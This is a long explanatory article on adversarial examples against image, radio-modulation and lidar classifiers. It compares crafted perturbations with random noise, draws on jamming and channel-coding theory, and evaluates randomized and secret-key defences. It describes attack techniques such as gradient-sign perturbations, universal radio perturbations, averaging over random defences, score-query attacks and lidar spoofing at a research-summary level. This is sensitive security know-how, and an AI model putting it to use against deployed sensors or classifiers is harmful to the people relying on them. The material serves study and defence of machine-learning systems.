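In a control experiment, the researchers trained networks to recognise digits in pictures with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel as the attack's changes. The networks still got 86 to 90 per cent of the crafted examples wrong, about as many as a network without this training. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to the direction that misleads the classifier, so the training pictures rarely contained the kind of change the attack makes.

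The linear account also suggests why attacks transfer between models. If different networks learn similar weights for the same task, a perturbation aligned with one network's weights is also roughly aligned with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier on adversarial examples that both got wrong, and the two gave the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. A third model, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern, gave the same wrong answer as the deep network in 54.3 per cent of the cases where both were wrong.

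### When the boundary bends

Deep networks aren't linear, so the factor of $N$ needs a separate argument. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, supplied one based on the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the network's answer changes. Let $r^*$ be the shortest perturbation that carries a given picture across the boundary. Now confine the attacker to a randomly chosen set of $m$ perpendicular directions and their combinations, and let him find the shortest perturbation $r_S$ within it. For a flat boundary, with high probability,

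$$\|r_S\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{m}}\;\|r^*\|$$

This is because a random set of $m$ directions captures on average a fraction $m/N$ of the energy of any fixed direction, including the one straight to the boundary. Setting $m = N$ gives the unrestricted attacker, and $m = 1$ gives random noise, which must be about $\sqrt{N}$ times larger to reach the boundary. The guarantee is loose for a single random direction, which may run almost parallel to the boundary, but it is tight for 250 or more.

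A defence that hides part of the model may leave an attacker able to use only some of the directions. If he can use a random 1 per cent of them, he needs a perturbation ten times as long as he would with all of them, which is 20 dB more power. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that is still 15 dB less power than random noise would need.

The theorem covers curved boundaries only if they curve gently. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary from either side without crossing it. The formula holds, with slightly wider limits, if the ball's radius is at least $5N/m$ times the picture's distance from the boundary. This condition is demanding, because for random noise on a 224 by 224 colour photograph the radius would have to exceed 750,000 times that distance.

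They checked the formula on four network and dataset combinations, using 1,000 pictures for each. The measured perturbations were on average at most 10 per cent longer than predicted, even when $m$ was only a hundredth of $N$. Cross-sections through the boundaries also looked nearly flat, except where three categories met. Applying the formula to a single random direction on a large photograph, where $m$ is a far smaller fraction of $N$, is still an extrapolation, though a picture in the paper is consistent with it. Noise strong enough to change the classifier's label from cauliflower to artichoke was plain to see, and the crafted perturbation wasn't.

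Other evidence counts against the strict form of the linear explanation. Many networks consist of exactly linear pieces joined at creases. If the explanation were strictly true, a picture and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they don't, and that a line in the direction of the attack crosses more creases than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The factor of $N$ can still hold, because it requires the boundary to be nearly flat but doesn't require the score to change linearly on the way there.

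### Pictures that fill only a few dimensions

A photograph has far fewer than 150,528 independent features, since neighbouring pixels usually look alike. But even if $k$ directions account for nearly all the variation among natural pictures, the formula still uses $N$, because noise affects every pixel and its energy spreads over all $N$ directions. The ratio falls to $k$ only if something confines both the noise and the attack to those $k$ directions. With $k = 100$, this would reduce the attacker's advantage on CIFAR-10 from 35 to 20 dB.

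Low dimension has a more direct effect on how close the boundary comes to the pictures. The training pictures hardly vary in the other $N-k$ directions, so a classifier can respond to changes in those directions in almost any way without making more mistakes in training. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reviews this idea, including Tanay and Griffin's 2016 argument that boundaries tilt and pass close to the data along directions of low variance. It also notes that Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples in 2019 that stay among the natural-looking pictures, so the unused directions can't explain all adversarial examples.

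### Fragile patterns that really do predict the category

In the explanations so far, the direction of the attack is a defect of the model. On a rival account, it often corresponds to something useful in the data. Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs using two independent measurements. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it is more reliable. If both follow bell curves, the first alone gives the right answer 84 per cent of the time. Combining the two with the best weights, 1 for the first and 40 for the second, raises that to almost 99 per cent.

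An average cat now scores $1 + 40\times 0.1 = 5$ and lies $5/\sqrt{1^2+40^2}$, or 0.125, from the boundary. With a classifier that used only the first measurement, that distance would be 1. Adding the second measurement removes most of the errors, but it also cuts the perturbation an attacker needs by a factor of eight, or 18 dB in power.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "non-robust features" for measurements like the second. It defines a feature as useful if it correlates with the correct label, and as non-robust if a permitted perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards usefulness regardless of robustness. For a simplified model with two bell-shaped clouds of data, Ilyas and colleagues prove that the extra error under attack depends on how unevenly the data vary in different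 directions. For a given total variance, this extra error is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction.

Their main experiment used photographs that looked mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, the researchers picked another category at random and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the picture as that category. The network might now classify a picture of a dog as a cat, while a person would still see a dog. They labelled every altered picture with its new category, trained a new network on only these pictures, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

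| Labels in the training set | Correct on normal CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% |
| Random category, with matching perturbation | 63.3% |
| Fixed wrong category, with matching perturbation | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent. In the third row, all images in a category received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible animals would do worse than chance. The new networks could have reached these scores only if the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs and help to identify them. In the second row, a little of the accuracy may come from visible content that the perturbation happened to strengthen, but Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate that this effect is small.

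If this account is right, the attacker doesn't have to steal a code from the model, because the data contain it and anyone with similar data can train a network to find it. This fits the RAND experiment, in which an attacker without access to the model still did about 85 per cent of the damage. Ilyas and colleagues also found that transferred attacks most often fooled the types of network that learned most from the mislabelled pictures.

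### Which explanation holds

Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes, and Crawford and colleagues have since measured how much those causes contribute. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting points. A perturbation that exploits a pattern in the data should also sway the other copies, while one that exploits a quirk of a single network should barely affect them. The right-hand column gives the share of successful attacks that moved the copies' average output less than a tenth as far as a real change of category would.

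| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Attacks on a quirk of one network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Both kinds exist. Very small perturbations mostly exploit quirks, but at 8/255, the usual budget, almost all successful attacks use patterns that the copies share. The researchers also deliberately made examples that didn't transfer, then slightly shifted, rotated or recoloured the pictures. The network returned to the correct answer 86 per cent of the time, whereas ordinary attacks still produced their wrong answer 95 per cent of the time after the same changes.

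The quirks are the closest thing a trained network has to a private code, and keeping the weights secret mainly protects these quirks. The method depends on similar networks learning the same patterns, which the researchers warn may not hold for every design. They regard the two kinds as ends of a spectrum.

Another recent explanation involves superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features therefore overlap, like radio transmitters' codes that aren't quite perpendicular. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that attacks exploit this overlap. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed superposition. In a full-sized image network, they showed only the second effect.

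*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to the fragile features. Training on adversarial examples makes a network abandon them, so it has fewer features to represent and they overlap less. On an artificial dataset whose fragile features were known in advance, the network dropped exactly those, so reduced superposition is at least partly a consequence of dropping fragile features. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that researchers had no consensus on the basic mechanism, and the later work seems to show that several causes contribute.

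### Noise and crafted signals against a radio classifier

Radio allows a direct comparison of noise and crafted perturbations, because both can arrive at the same receiver with the same power. The task is to identify a signal's modulation, the scheme by which a transmitter varies a radio wave to carry data. An eavesdropper usually has to know the scheme to decode anything. The standard test collection has 220,000 simulated signals in 11 schemes, with signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB. Each signal has 128 samples of two numbers each, so $N$ is 256.

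Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a network trained on half of this collection. When they had full knowledge of the network and each signal, they could make the network wrong every time with a perturbation no stronger than the background noise, at all three signal-to-noise ratios they plotted. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still reduced its accuracy considerably.

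A real attacker wouldn't know the signal in advance, so the researchers also made a universal perturbation, a single pattern that can be added to any signal. They calculated the most damaging direction for each signal in a sample and took the direction that those had most in common. At 10 dB below the signal, this pattern halved the network's accuracy and did much more damage than random noise of equal power. A pattern calculated on a different network and shifted by a random amount in time worked nearly as well, so the attacker didn't need access to the model or synchronisation with the signal.

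Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, used the fast gradient sign method on a similar network and the same collection. A perturbation 10 dB below the signal reduced accuracy to below the level of random guessing. Gaussian noise had to be 8 dB stronger to have the same effect.

The factor of $N$ would suggest an advantage of 24 dB. The actual advantage is smaller, probably because a 24 dB advantage would require noise 14 dB stronger than the signal, and noise buries the signal well before that point. The geometry describes only how noise pushes a readable signal across a nearby boundary. The attack also took only a single step, so a better one might have a larger advantage.

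Their test of longer inputs fits the geometry better. They trained three networks on windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the longest window gave the best accuracy. It lost that lead once the perturbation came within about 55 dB of the signal, and within 15 dB the order had reversed completely, with the shortest window best. The longer input gave the attacker more samples to perturb, whereas a longer code makes a spread-spectrum link harder to jam.

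### What the radio channel takes from the attacker

In these tests the researchers added the perturbation directly to the classifier's input, as if the attacker had access to the inside of the receiver. A transmitted perturbation arrives weakened by distance and rotated in phase. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, explain that it may therefore point in a different direction from the one the attacker calculated. For a linear classifier, a phase error of $\theta$ leaves only $\cos\theta$ of the intended effect. An error of 60 degrees halves the effect, 90 degrees cancels it, and beyond that the perturbation pushes the score towards the correct answer. To prevent this, the attacker must estimate the channel, which may keep changing. An attacker who trains a stand-in model must also collect the training signals through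 a channel of his own.

Flowers and colleagues simulated some of these losses. In their scenario the sender disguises his own signal from an eavesdropper's classifier while a friendly receiver still has to read it. Three imperfections reduced the effect of the disguise:

- **Noise.** One two-phase signal carried a perturbation 10 dB below its own strength. When the researchers added noise at half the perturbation's power, the classifier on average identified the signal correctly again. Individual examples of two more complex schemes showed no such recovery.
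- **Frequency error.** An error of a tenth of a per cent of the sampling rate left the eavesdropper's accuracy about 10 per cent higher than with perfect tuning.
- **Timing error.** With the perturbation 12 dB below the signal, a shift of four samples, half the length of one data symbol, raised accuracy by 20 per cent.

These effects are much milder than the loss a jammer suffers when it misses a spreading code, and Sadeghi and Larsson's universal pattern avoids most of the timing problem. But the disguise also makes the signal harder for the friendly receiver to read. With the simple two-phase scheme at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the eavesdropper was right only 20 per cent of the time when the perturbation was 8 dB below the signal, but the sender needed about 2 dB more power to keep the same bit error rate. With a dense scheme of 16 signal states, a perturbation 4 dB below the signal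 corrupted about 16 per cent of the bits even without noise.

Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, study the same disguise. They include an "oracle" attacker, who knows the exact noise at the receiver, only as a benchmark, since a real transmitter can change only what it sends. They also find that an eavesdropper can make his classifier much more robust to both noise and disguise by training it on signals with many different noise levels. For the digit networks, by contrast, random noise in training barely helped.

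In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence based on the assumption that clean radio signals occupy few dimensions. They train a second network to turn a noisy signal into the nearest plausible clean one, then classify the result. They compared this method with a classifier trained on adversarial examples, using signals of 1,024 samples in 24 schemes at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. In relative terms, their method's accuracy was 10 per cent higher on clean signals, at least 21 per cent higher against the type of attack used to train the other classifier, and at least 40 per cent higher against stronger attacks of types not used in that training.

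The denoiser has to compromise between removing the attack and preserving the signal. It did consistently worse against a method designed to produce transferable perturbations than against comparable attacks of equal strength. Filtering to a few dimensions also removes random noise more reliably than it removes an attack, because an attacker who knows the filter can put power into the directions it lets through.

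## Secret keys and random choice inside a classifier

An attacker's advantage over a classifier comes from knowing its weights, so an obvious defence is to add something the attacker doesn't know. The classifier could transform its input with a fixed secret key, or make a new random choice for each input. Information theorists have studied since 1960 how much such a secret helps a radio link under jamming, and their simplest example also shows where the secret has to be.

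### The adder channel

Suppose a sender transmits a 0 or a 1 while a jammer also transmits a 0 or a 1, and the receiver gets only the sum:

$$Y = X + S$$

A sum of 0 or 2 reveals both bits. A sum of 1 could have come about either way round.

The sender and receiver have agreed on a codebook, which assigns a string of bits (a codeword) to each message. The jammer knows the codebook but not the sender's message, so he picks a message at random and transmits its codeword. The receiver gets the digit-by-digit sum of the two codewords. If message A is 0011 and message B is 0101, the receiver gets 0112 whether the sender transmits A and the jammer B, or the reverse. At best the receiver can tell that the two messages were A and B, and must then guess which was the sender's. With $M$ equally likely messages, the jammer's choice differs from the sender's with probability $1-1/M$, so the receiver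 is wrong at least $(1-1/M)/2$ of the time. That is a quarter for two messages and nearly a half for many. Longer codewords don't reduce this error, so the channel's capacity is zero.

Shared randomness fixes this. The sender and receiver share a string of random bits that the jammer doesn't have, and the sender flips each bit of his codeword wherever the secret bit is 1. Whatever the jammer transmits, each bit the sender transmits now matches the jammer's with probability one half, independently of the others. If the two bits match, their sum is 0 or 2, and the receiver reads the sender's bit and undoes any flip. If they differ, the sum is 1, and the receiver treats that position as an erasure, which he knows is unreliable and ignores. About half the positions survive. An error-correcting code can fill in erasures at known positions, so the link can carry close to half a bit per use. No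 scheme can do better, because a jammer who sends random bits already erases half the sender's bits.

### When imitation works

The same attack works on any channel where the jammer can imitate the sender well enough. Let $W(y|x,s)$ be the probability that the receiver gets $y$ when the sender transmits $x$ and the jammer $s$. The channel is symmetrizable if the jammer has a rule $U(s|x)$, possibly random, for turning the sender's symbols into jamming symbols so that, for any two symbols $a$ and $b$ and any output $y$,

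$$\sum_s W(y|a,s)\,U(s|b) = \sum_s W(y|b,s)\,U(s|a)$$

The left side describes a sender who transmits $a$ while the jammer imitates $b$, and the right side describes the reverse. On the adder channel, the jammer's rule is to copy the input it is imitating, $s = x$.

David Blackwell, Leo Breiman and Aram Thomasian introduced these channels in 1960 under the name of arbitrarily varying channels. They found the capacity, the highest rate at which messages get through reliably, for a sender and receiver who pick their code at random and keep the choice from the jammer. It is

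$$C_r = \max_{P_X}\min_{P_S} I(X;Y)$$

where $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits that $Y$ reveals about $X$, the sender chooses how often to use each symbol, and the jammer does the same. On the adder channel, if the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often and the jammer sends a 1 with probability $q$, then $I = 1 - h(q)/2$. Here $h(q)$ is the entropy of the jammer's choice, which peaks at one bit when $q$ is a half, and this gives the half bit again.

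Rudolf Ahlswede proved in 1978 that without shared randomness the capacity is either $C_r$ or zero. Ten years later, Imre Csiszár and Prakash Narayan settled which of the two it is for a given channel. The capacity is zero exactly when the channel is symmetrizable, as summarised in *Compound Arbitrarily Varying Channels* (Chaudhuri, Sangwan and colleagues, 2021). These theorems assume that the jammer knows the code but not the message, and that the error rate is averaged over all messages.

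The secret can be short because the number of codes to choose from need only grow as a power of the message length. With $n^2$ codes, a message of a million symbols needs about 40 secret bits. On a channel that isn't symmetrizable, the sender can transmit those bits at the start, since the jammer in this model doesn't hear the transmission. On a symmetrizable channel, the sender can't communicate even one bit. In *Entanglement Enabled Data Transmission over an Arbitrarily Varying Channel*, Nötzel and Seitz (2026) therefore ask how two stations could establish a secret while the jammer is active. Their answer requires entangled states of light.

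A radio jammer has limited power instead of a limited alphabet. *Quadratically Constrained Myopic Adversarial Channels* (Zhang, Vatedka and colleagues, 2018) reviews results for this case. The sender and receiver need no shared secret if the jammer can't hear the transmission and is weaker than the sender. When his power reaches the sender's, the capacity without a key drops abruptly from half a bit per symbol to zero, because he then has enough power to send a codeword of his own. A key of about $\log n$ bits restores a positive rate. Spread-spectrum links work even when the jammer is much stronger than the sender. The GPS receiver in the earlier example tolerates jamming 1,260 times as strong as the signal, but not if the jammer uses the codeword attack and transmits the public civil code himself.

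A jammer who sees the transmitted signal is even more effective, because he can send half the difference between a false codeword and the true one. This puts the received signal exactly midway between the two and takes only half the sender's power. A shared key defeats this attack too, as long as the jammer has less power than the sender. Once he has as much, he can cancel the signal outright, and no key helps. Someone attacking a classifier can often see the original input in the same way, since he starts from the picture he is going to alter.

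### Is a picture like a codeword?

To apply the theory to a classifier, we can treat the true category as the message, the picture as the codeword and the perturbation as the jamming. An attack that no classifier could withstand would make an altered picture of a cat identical to an altered picture of a dog. This hardly ever happens under the usual perturbation budget, because people still see a cat in the altered cat picture. The picture still contains the information needed to classify it correctly, but the classifier gets it wrong, whereas on the adder channel no receiver could have done any better.

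A perfect classifier wouldn't need a secret, so the theorems don't prove that classifiers need one. Whether random choice helps the imperfect classifiers people can build is a separate question, which several groups have treated as a game between defender and attacker.

### When a random mixture beats a fixed classifier

In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) consider a defender who keeps several classifiers and draws one at random for each input. The attacker knows the classifiers and their probabilities but not which one will be drawn. Inputs belong to one of two categories, and the attacker can move each input by at most a fixed distance. He doesn't randomise his attack, and he incurs a penalty either for each input he changes or in proportion to how far he moves it.

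Under these assumptions, no fixed classifier and fixed attack are in balance, because once the defender adjusts to the best attack, a different attack becomes the best one. Pinot and colleagues also prove that a mixture of classifiers can beat any fixed classifier $h_1$ in the worst case, and show how to build one. The best attack on $h_1$ leaves most inputs alone and pushes those near the boundary just across it. The mixture uses $h_1$ most of the time and otherwise uses $h_2$, the best classifier for data altered in that way. An input pushed just across the first boundary fools $h_1$ but not $h_2$, so the attacker incurs the penalty for altering it but causes an error only when $h_1$ is chosen. The proof requires the probability of choosing $h_1$ to exceed both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per altered input on a scale where an error is worth 1.

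Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, drop the penalty and let the attacker also randomise, still knowing the defender's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. They prove that the game has a definite value, and that the defender can get as close to it as he likes with a suitable mixture, even if he must commit to that mixture first. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, later gave a training method whose idealised, continuous-time version converges to an equilibrium between attacker and defender.

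Meunier and colleagues illustrate the benefit of random choice with points on a line. Half the data are in category −1 and sit at 0, and the other half are in category +1 and split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier assigns +1 only to the left of −½, the other only to the right of ½. The attacker can make either of them wrong every time. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the error rate falls to three quarters, because the attacker must move a point at 0 either left or right and can fool only one of the two classifiers with it.

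The example is a weaker case for random choice than it looks, because a classifier that ignores its input and always answers −1 is wrong only half the time, whatever the attacker does. No defence does better, because the attacker can move every point to 0, where the two categories can't be told apart, as on the adder channel. The coin toss does help a defender who has only those two classifiers.

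More generally, Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues proved in 2023 that with two categories, and an attacker who has a fixed budget and faces no penalty, some fixed classifier is always at least as good as the mixture. To see why, let $m(x)$ be the probability that the mixture answers "cat" for input $x$. Each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 gives a fixed classifier that answers "cat" whenever $m(x) > t$. For a given picture of a cat, let $m_{\min}$ be the lowest value of $m$ the attacker can reach. He fools the mixture with probability $1-m_{\min}$. He fools the fixed classifier if $t \ge m_{\min}$, which also has probability $1-m_{\min}$ when $t$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for dogs. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed classifiers have exactly the mixture's error rate, so at least one of them is no worse than the mixture.

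The candidates for a fixed classifier to replace a mixture of two are the more probable classifier alone, a combination that answers "cat" if either does, and one that answers "cat" only if both do. In the example on the line, the last of these always answers −1. Pinot's theorem still holds because the attacker incurs the full penalty even when the randomly drawn classifier isn't fooled. Whether randomness helps therefore depends on whether each attempt carries a penalty for the attacker, and on whether the defender can build the fixed classifier that would replace the mixture.

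Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture on CIFAR-10. A single network trained on adversarial examples kept 42 per cent accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, the usual limit. A mixture that used such a network 80 per cent of the time and a second network 20 per cent of the time kept 55 per cent. Against a different attack, which limited the total length of the change to 0.8, the single network kept 35 per cent and the mixture 53 per cent.

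The last number is doubtful. Suppose the attacker targets only the first network. The mixture would then score at most 0.8 × 35 + 20, or 48 per cent, even if the second network were always right. The attack in the test left it at 53 per cent, so that attack was weaker than this simpler one, provided that the mixture's first network was about as robust as the one tested alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag reported in 2022 that such ensembles were less robust than a single adversarially trained network when the attack was designed for mixtures.

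### Averaging over the random choices

An attacker who doesn't know the draw can prepare for all the draws at once. The method is called expectation over transformation. Instead of following the slope of the error for one version of the classifier, he samples many versions, averages their slopes and follows the average:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y)$$

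Here $r$ is the random choice, $f_r$ is the resulting classifier, and $L$ is its error on the correct label $y$. This method produced the 3D-printed turtle that a vision system labelled a rifle, using camera angles and lighting in place of a defender's random choices.

Each slope has a part that all versions share and a random part that differs with each draw. Averaging $n$ independent samples leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the random part by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If the random part is three times as large as the shared part, the correlation with the shared direction is 0.32 for a single sample and 0.96 for the average of a hundred.

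A jammer can't find a useful direction of attack by averaging over all possible spreading codes, because each chip is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the average is zero. Random versions of a classifier can't be unrelated like this, because they all have to classify the same images correctly. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that many attacks exploit patterns in the data, the versions will also rely on some of the same patterns.

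How much they share depends on the defence. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, studied one of the most random defences. The defender adds noise to the picture, removes it with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise), and classifies the result. On CIFAR-10 this system labelled 86 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. Under attack at 8/255, its accuracy depended heavily on what the attacker had.

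| How the attacker computed the slope | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| From single random draws | 71.9% |
| Averaged over many draws | 59.3% |
| From the draw the defender then used | 23.7% |

The random draw thus works like a key, and keeping it secret accounts for most of the apparent protection. Perturbations computed for two different draws had a correlation of 0.08, and averaging raised the correlation with the ideal attack to 0.17. If only the part along the ideal direction mattered, an attacker without the draw would need about 22 dB more power than one who had it, and averaging would cut that to about 15 dB. Random noise would need 35 dB more on pictures of this size. The real attacks did better than this simple geometric estimate, perhaps because many other directions also mislead the classifier.

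Liu and Wei count only the 23.7 per cent as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to the difficulty of aiming. That seems too strict for a system in service, where the attacker doesn't know the next random draw. But the higher figures depend on how well the attacker computes the slope. The designers of an early version of this defence estimated it indirectly and reported 70.6 per cent. A later group computed the slope in full, averaged it over the random draws and got about 47 per cent, and another group's test gave about 46. A new draw for each submission also lets the attacker try the same picture again. If a picture gets past the defence 40 per cent of the time, an attacker who submits it five times has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

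### Random answers to an attacker who asks questions

The case for randomness is stronger against attackers who can only send inputs to a model and see the scores it returns. Such an attacker changes the picture slightly and keeps the change if the correct category's score falls. The best methods of this kind need only a few dozen queries to produce one adversarial example.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the model's raw scores by a random positive number before converting them into probabilities. The order of the categories stays the same, so the answer does too. But when the reported confidence falls, the attacker can't tell whether his change to the input or the multiplier caused it. In the paper's tests, this improved robustness to the Square attack, a strong method that tries square-shaped changes at random, by up to 80 per cent.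 It still did better than other randomised defences when the attacker averaged over repeated queries.

An attacker can average out random noise in a classifier's scores by repeating each query, much as a GPS receiver adds up 20 repetitions of the code to recover a weak signal. If the noise in a score is ten times as large as the change the attacker wants to detect, he needs roughly a hundred queries instead of one. This makes the attack more expensive if the service charges for queries, and easier to detect if it watches for repetition, but the attack is still possible.

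Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, make this objection to random defences in general. Their alternative adjusts the reported probabilities by a fixed rule, so an attacker has no randomness to average away. The rule makes the slope he estimates point away from the one he needs, but leaves the top answer unchanged. They report better protection than earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Sadeghzadeh is an author of both papers, so the question seems to be open even within one research group. A fixed rule can also be exploited, as Dashtbani and colleagues showed on an older defence that bent the scores into a wave. Their attack reversed direction whenever it stopped making progress, and its success rate rose by more than 35 per cent.

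Both new methods change only the classifier's scores and leave its decision boundary unchanged. Random scaling does nothing against attackers who use only the final label, though such attackers typically need thousands of queries. Neither method would stop an adversarial example that an attacker builds on a stand-in model and submits once.

### A fixed key in training and in use

The other way to give a classifier a secret is to train it with one. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) shuffle the pixels of every picture into a fixed secret order, train a network on the shuffled pictures, and shuffle each new picture the same way before classifying it. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which says that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the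 key. Their attacker knows the design and the training data and can see the final answers, but can't see the shuffled pictures. They concede that an attacker who could see them would easily find the key.

Under the same attacks, an ordinary network misclassified 92 to 100 per cent of handwritten digits, while the keyed network misclassified 9 to 18 per cent. The error rate on unaltered digits rose from 1 per cent to between 1.4 and 3 per cent. Guessing the key is hopeless because there are at least 10^1900 ways to order 784 pixels.

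Shuffling reduces accuracy much more on photographs. In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019), Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues report that a single secret order raised the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 21 to 47 per cent. Combining 25 networks, each with its own key, lowered the error rate only to 39 per cent. Zhang and colleagues at RAND also tried pixel shuffling on their small CIFAR-10 network, which started at 73 per cent accuracy and lost about 20 per cent of it. They write that shuffling made attacks much less effective but give no figure.

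Milder transforms reduce accuracy less. Taran and colleagues next broke each picture down into coarse and fine wave patterns, as JPEG compression does, and used the key to flip the signs of some of the finer ones. With up to 15 networks, the error rate was 19 to 21 per cent on unaltered photographs and 21 to 26 per cent under attack. Around 2020, AprilPyone and Kiya instead cut the picture into small square blocks and scrambled every block with the same key, by reordering its pixels or inverting some of their values. The blocks stay in place, so the network can still use the picture's large-scale layout. But there are fewer possible keys, because a block of 4 by 4 pixels can be reordered in only about $2\times10^{13}$ ways.

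The results under attack call for some caution because Taran and colleagues appear to have built their adversarial examples on an ordinary network and then tested them on the keyed ones. Most came from a method that looks for the smallest change that fools the network, so they lay just across the first network's decision boundary and might well have failed on any other network. Testing the examples on a second network without a key would have shown how much of the protection came from the key. The attacker could also have trained his own keyed networks and averaged over them, or used the answers he was allowed to see.

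### The key never reaches the scene

Flipping signs with a secret key is what a direct-sequence radio does with its chips, so the keyed classifier looks like a spread-spectrum receiver. The difference is in when the attack enters. Let $K$ be the secret transform, either a reordering or a set of sign flips. The radio sender transmits $Kx$, the jammer adds $\eta$ on the way, and the receiver undoes the transform:

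$$K^{-1}(Kx + \eta) = x + K^{-1}\eta$$

An anti-jamming receiver recovers the signal intact and scrambles the jamming. A camera, by contrast, receives $x + \eta$, with the attack $\eta$ already added to the image $x$, and the keyed classifier applies $K$ to both.

For a linear classifier the consequence is exact. Reordering and sign flips preserve all lengths and angles, so ordinary training on transformed pictures produces the weights $Kw$ where it would otherwise have produced $w$. The score of an altered picture is then

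$$(Kw)\cdot K(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\eta$$

The key cancels out, so an attacker who doesn't know it exists can train an ordinary classifier on similar data, compute $\eta$ from that classifier, and move the keyed classifier's score as far as if there were no key.

Most image networks, however, are affected by the transform. They detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffling separates the neighbours. A keyed network therefore has to rely on other patterns, which makes attacks built on ordinary networks transfer less well but also makes the network less accurate. This probably explains why shuffling reduced accuracy so much on photographs. It also suggests that the protection comes more from the network learning different patterns than from the attacker not knowing the key.

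On the adder channel, a keyed classifier would correspond to a sender who transmits his codeword unchanged and a receiver who uses the key to flip bits after they arrive. A sum of 1 would be as ambiguous as before, because the two signals merged before the key was applied. The key is worth half a bit per channel use only if the sender applies it before transmitting, which a road sign or a passing aircraft can't do because it shares no key with the camera.

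## Where the transfer is exact: systems whose defender also controls the sender

Some systems, unlike a camera, receive signals that their own side produced. A self-driving car's lidar fires its own laser pulses, a navigation service controls both its satellites and its users' reference data, and the operator of an image generator produces every picture it outputs. The defender can therefore add a secret to the signal before an attacker reaches it, as the operator of a spread-spectrum radio does.

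### A sensor that sends its own pulses

A lidar fires short infrared laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has reflected off an object 30 metres away. Thousands of these measurements form a point cloud, which a neural network searches for cars and pedestrians. A basic lidar treats any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength as its own echo, so an attacker with a suitable laser can move or invent points.

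Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, proposed that active sensors vary their probes at random and check that the response changes with them. An attacker's equipment needs time to detect and react to each change, and this delay reveals the attack. The researchers demonstrated the idea on magnetic wheel-speed sensors and on readers for radio tags. The transmitter and receiver are in the same box, so the random sequence never has to leave it.

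*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) studied nine commercial lidars. The Velodyne VLP-16, an older model, fires on a fixed schedule. The team's spoofer detected that timing with a light detector, then placed more than 6,000 false points in a chosen shape, such as a car. Newer lidars vary the interval between shots, originally to avoid interference from other lidars. One model's interval ranged from about 1.4 to 1.8 microseconds, and an attacker whose guess is off by 0.4 microseconds misplaces the false point by 60 metres. The team could not inject a chosen shape into any of the newer lidars. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) likewise reports that its attack on lidar-based positioning needs a known scan pattern.

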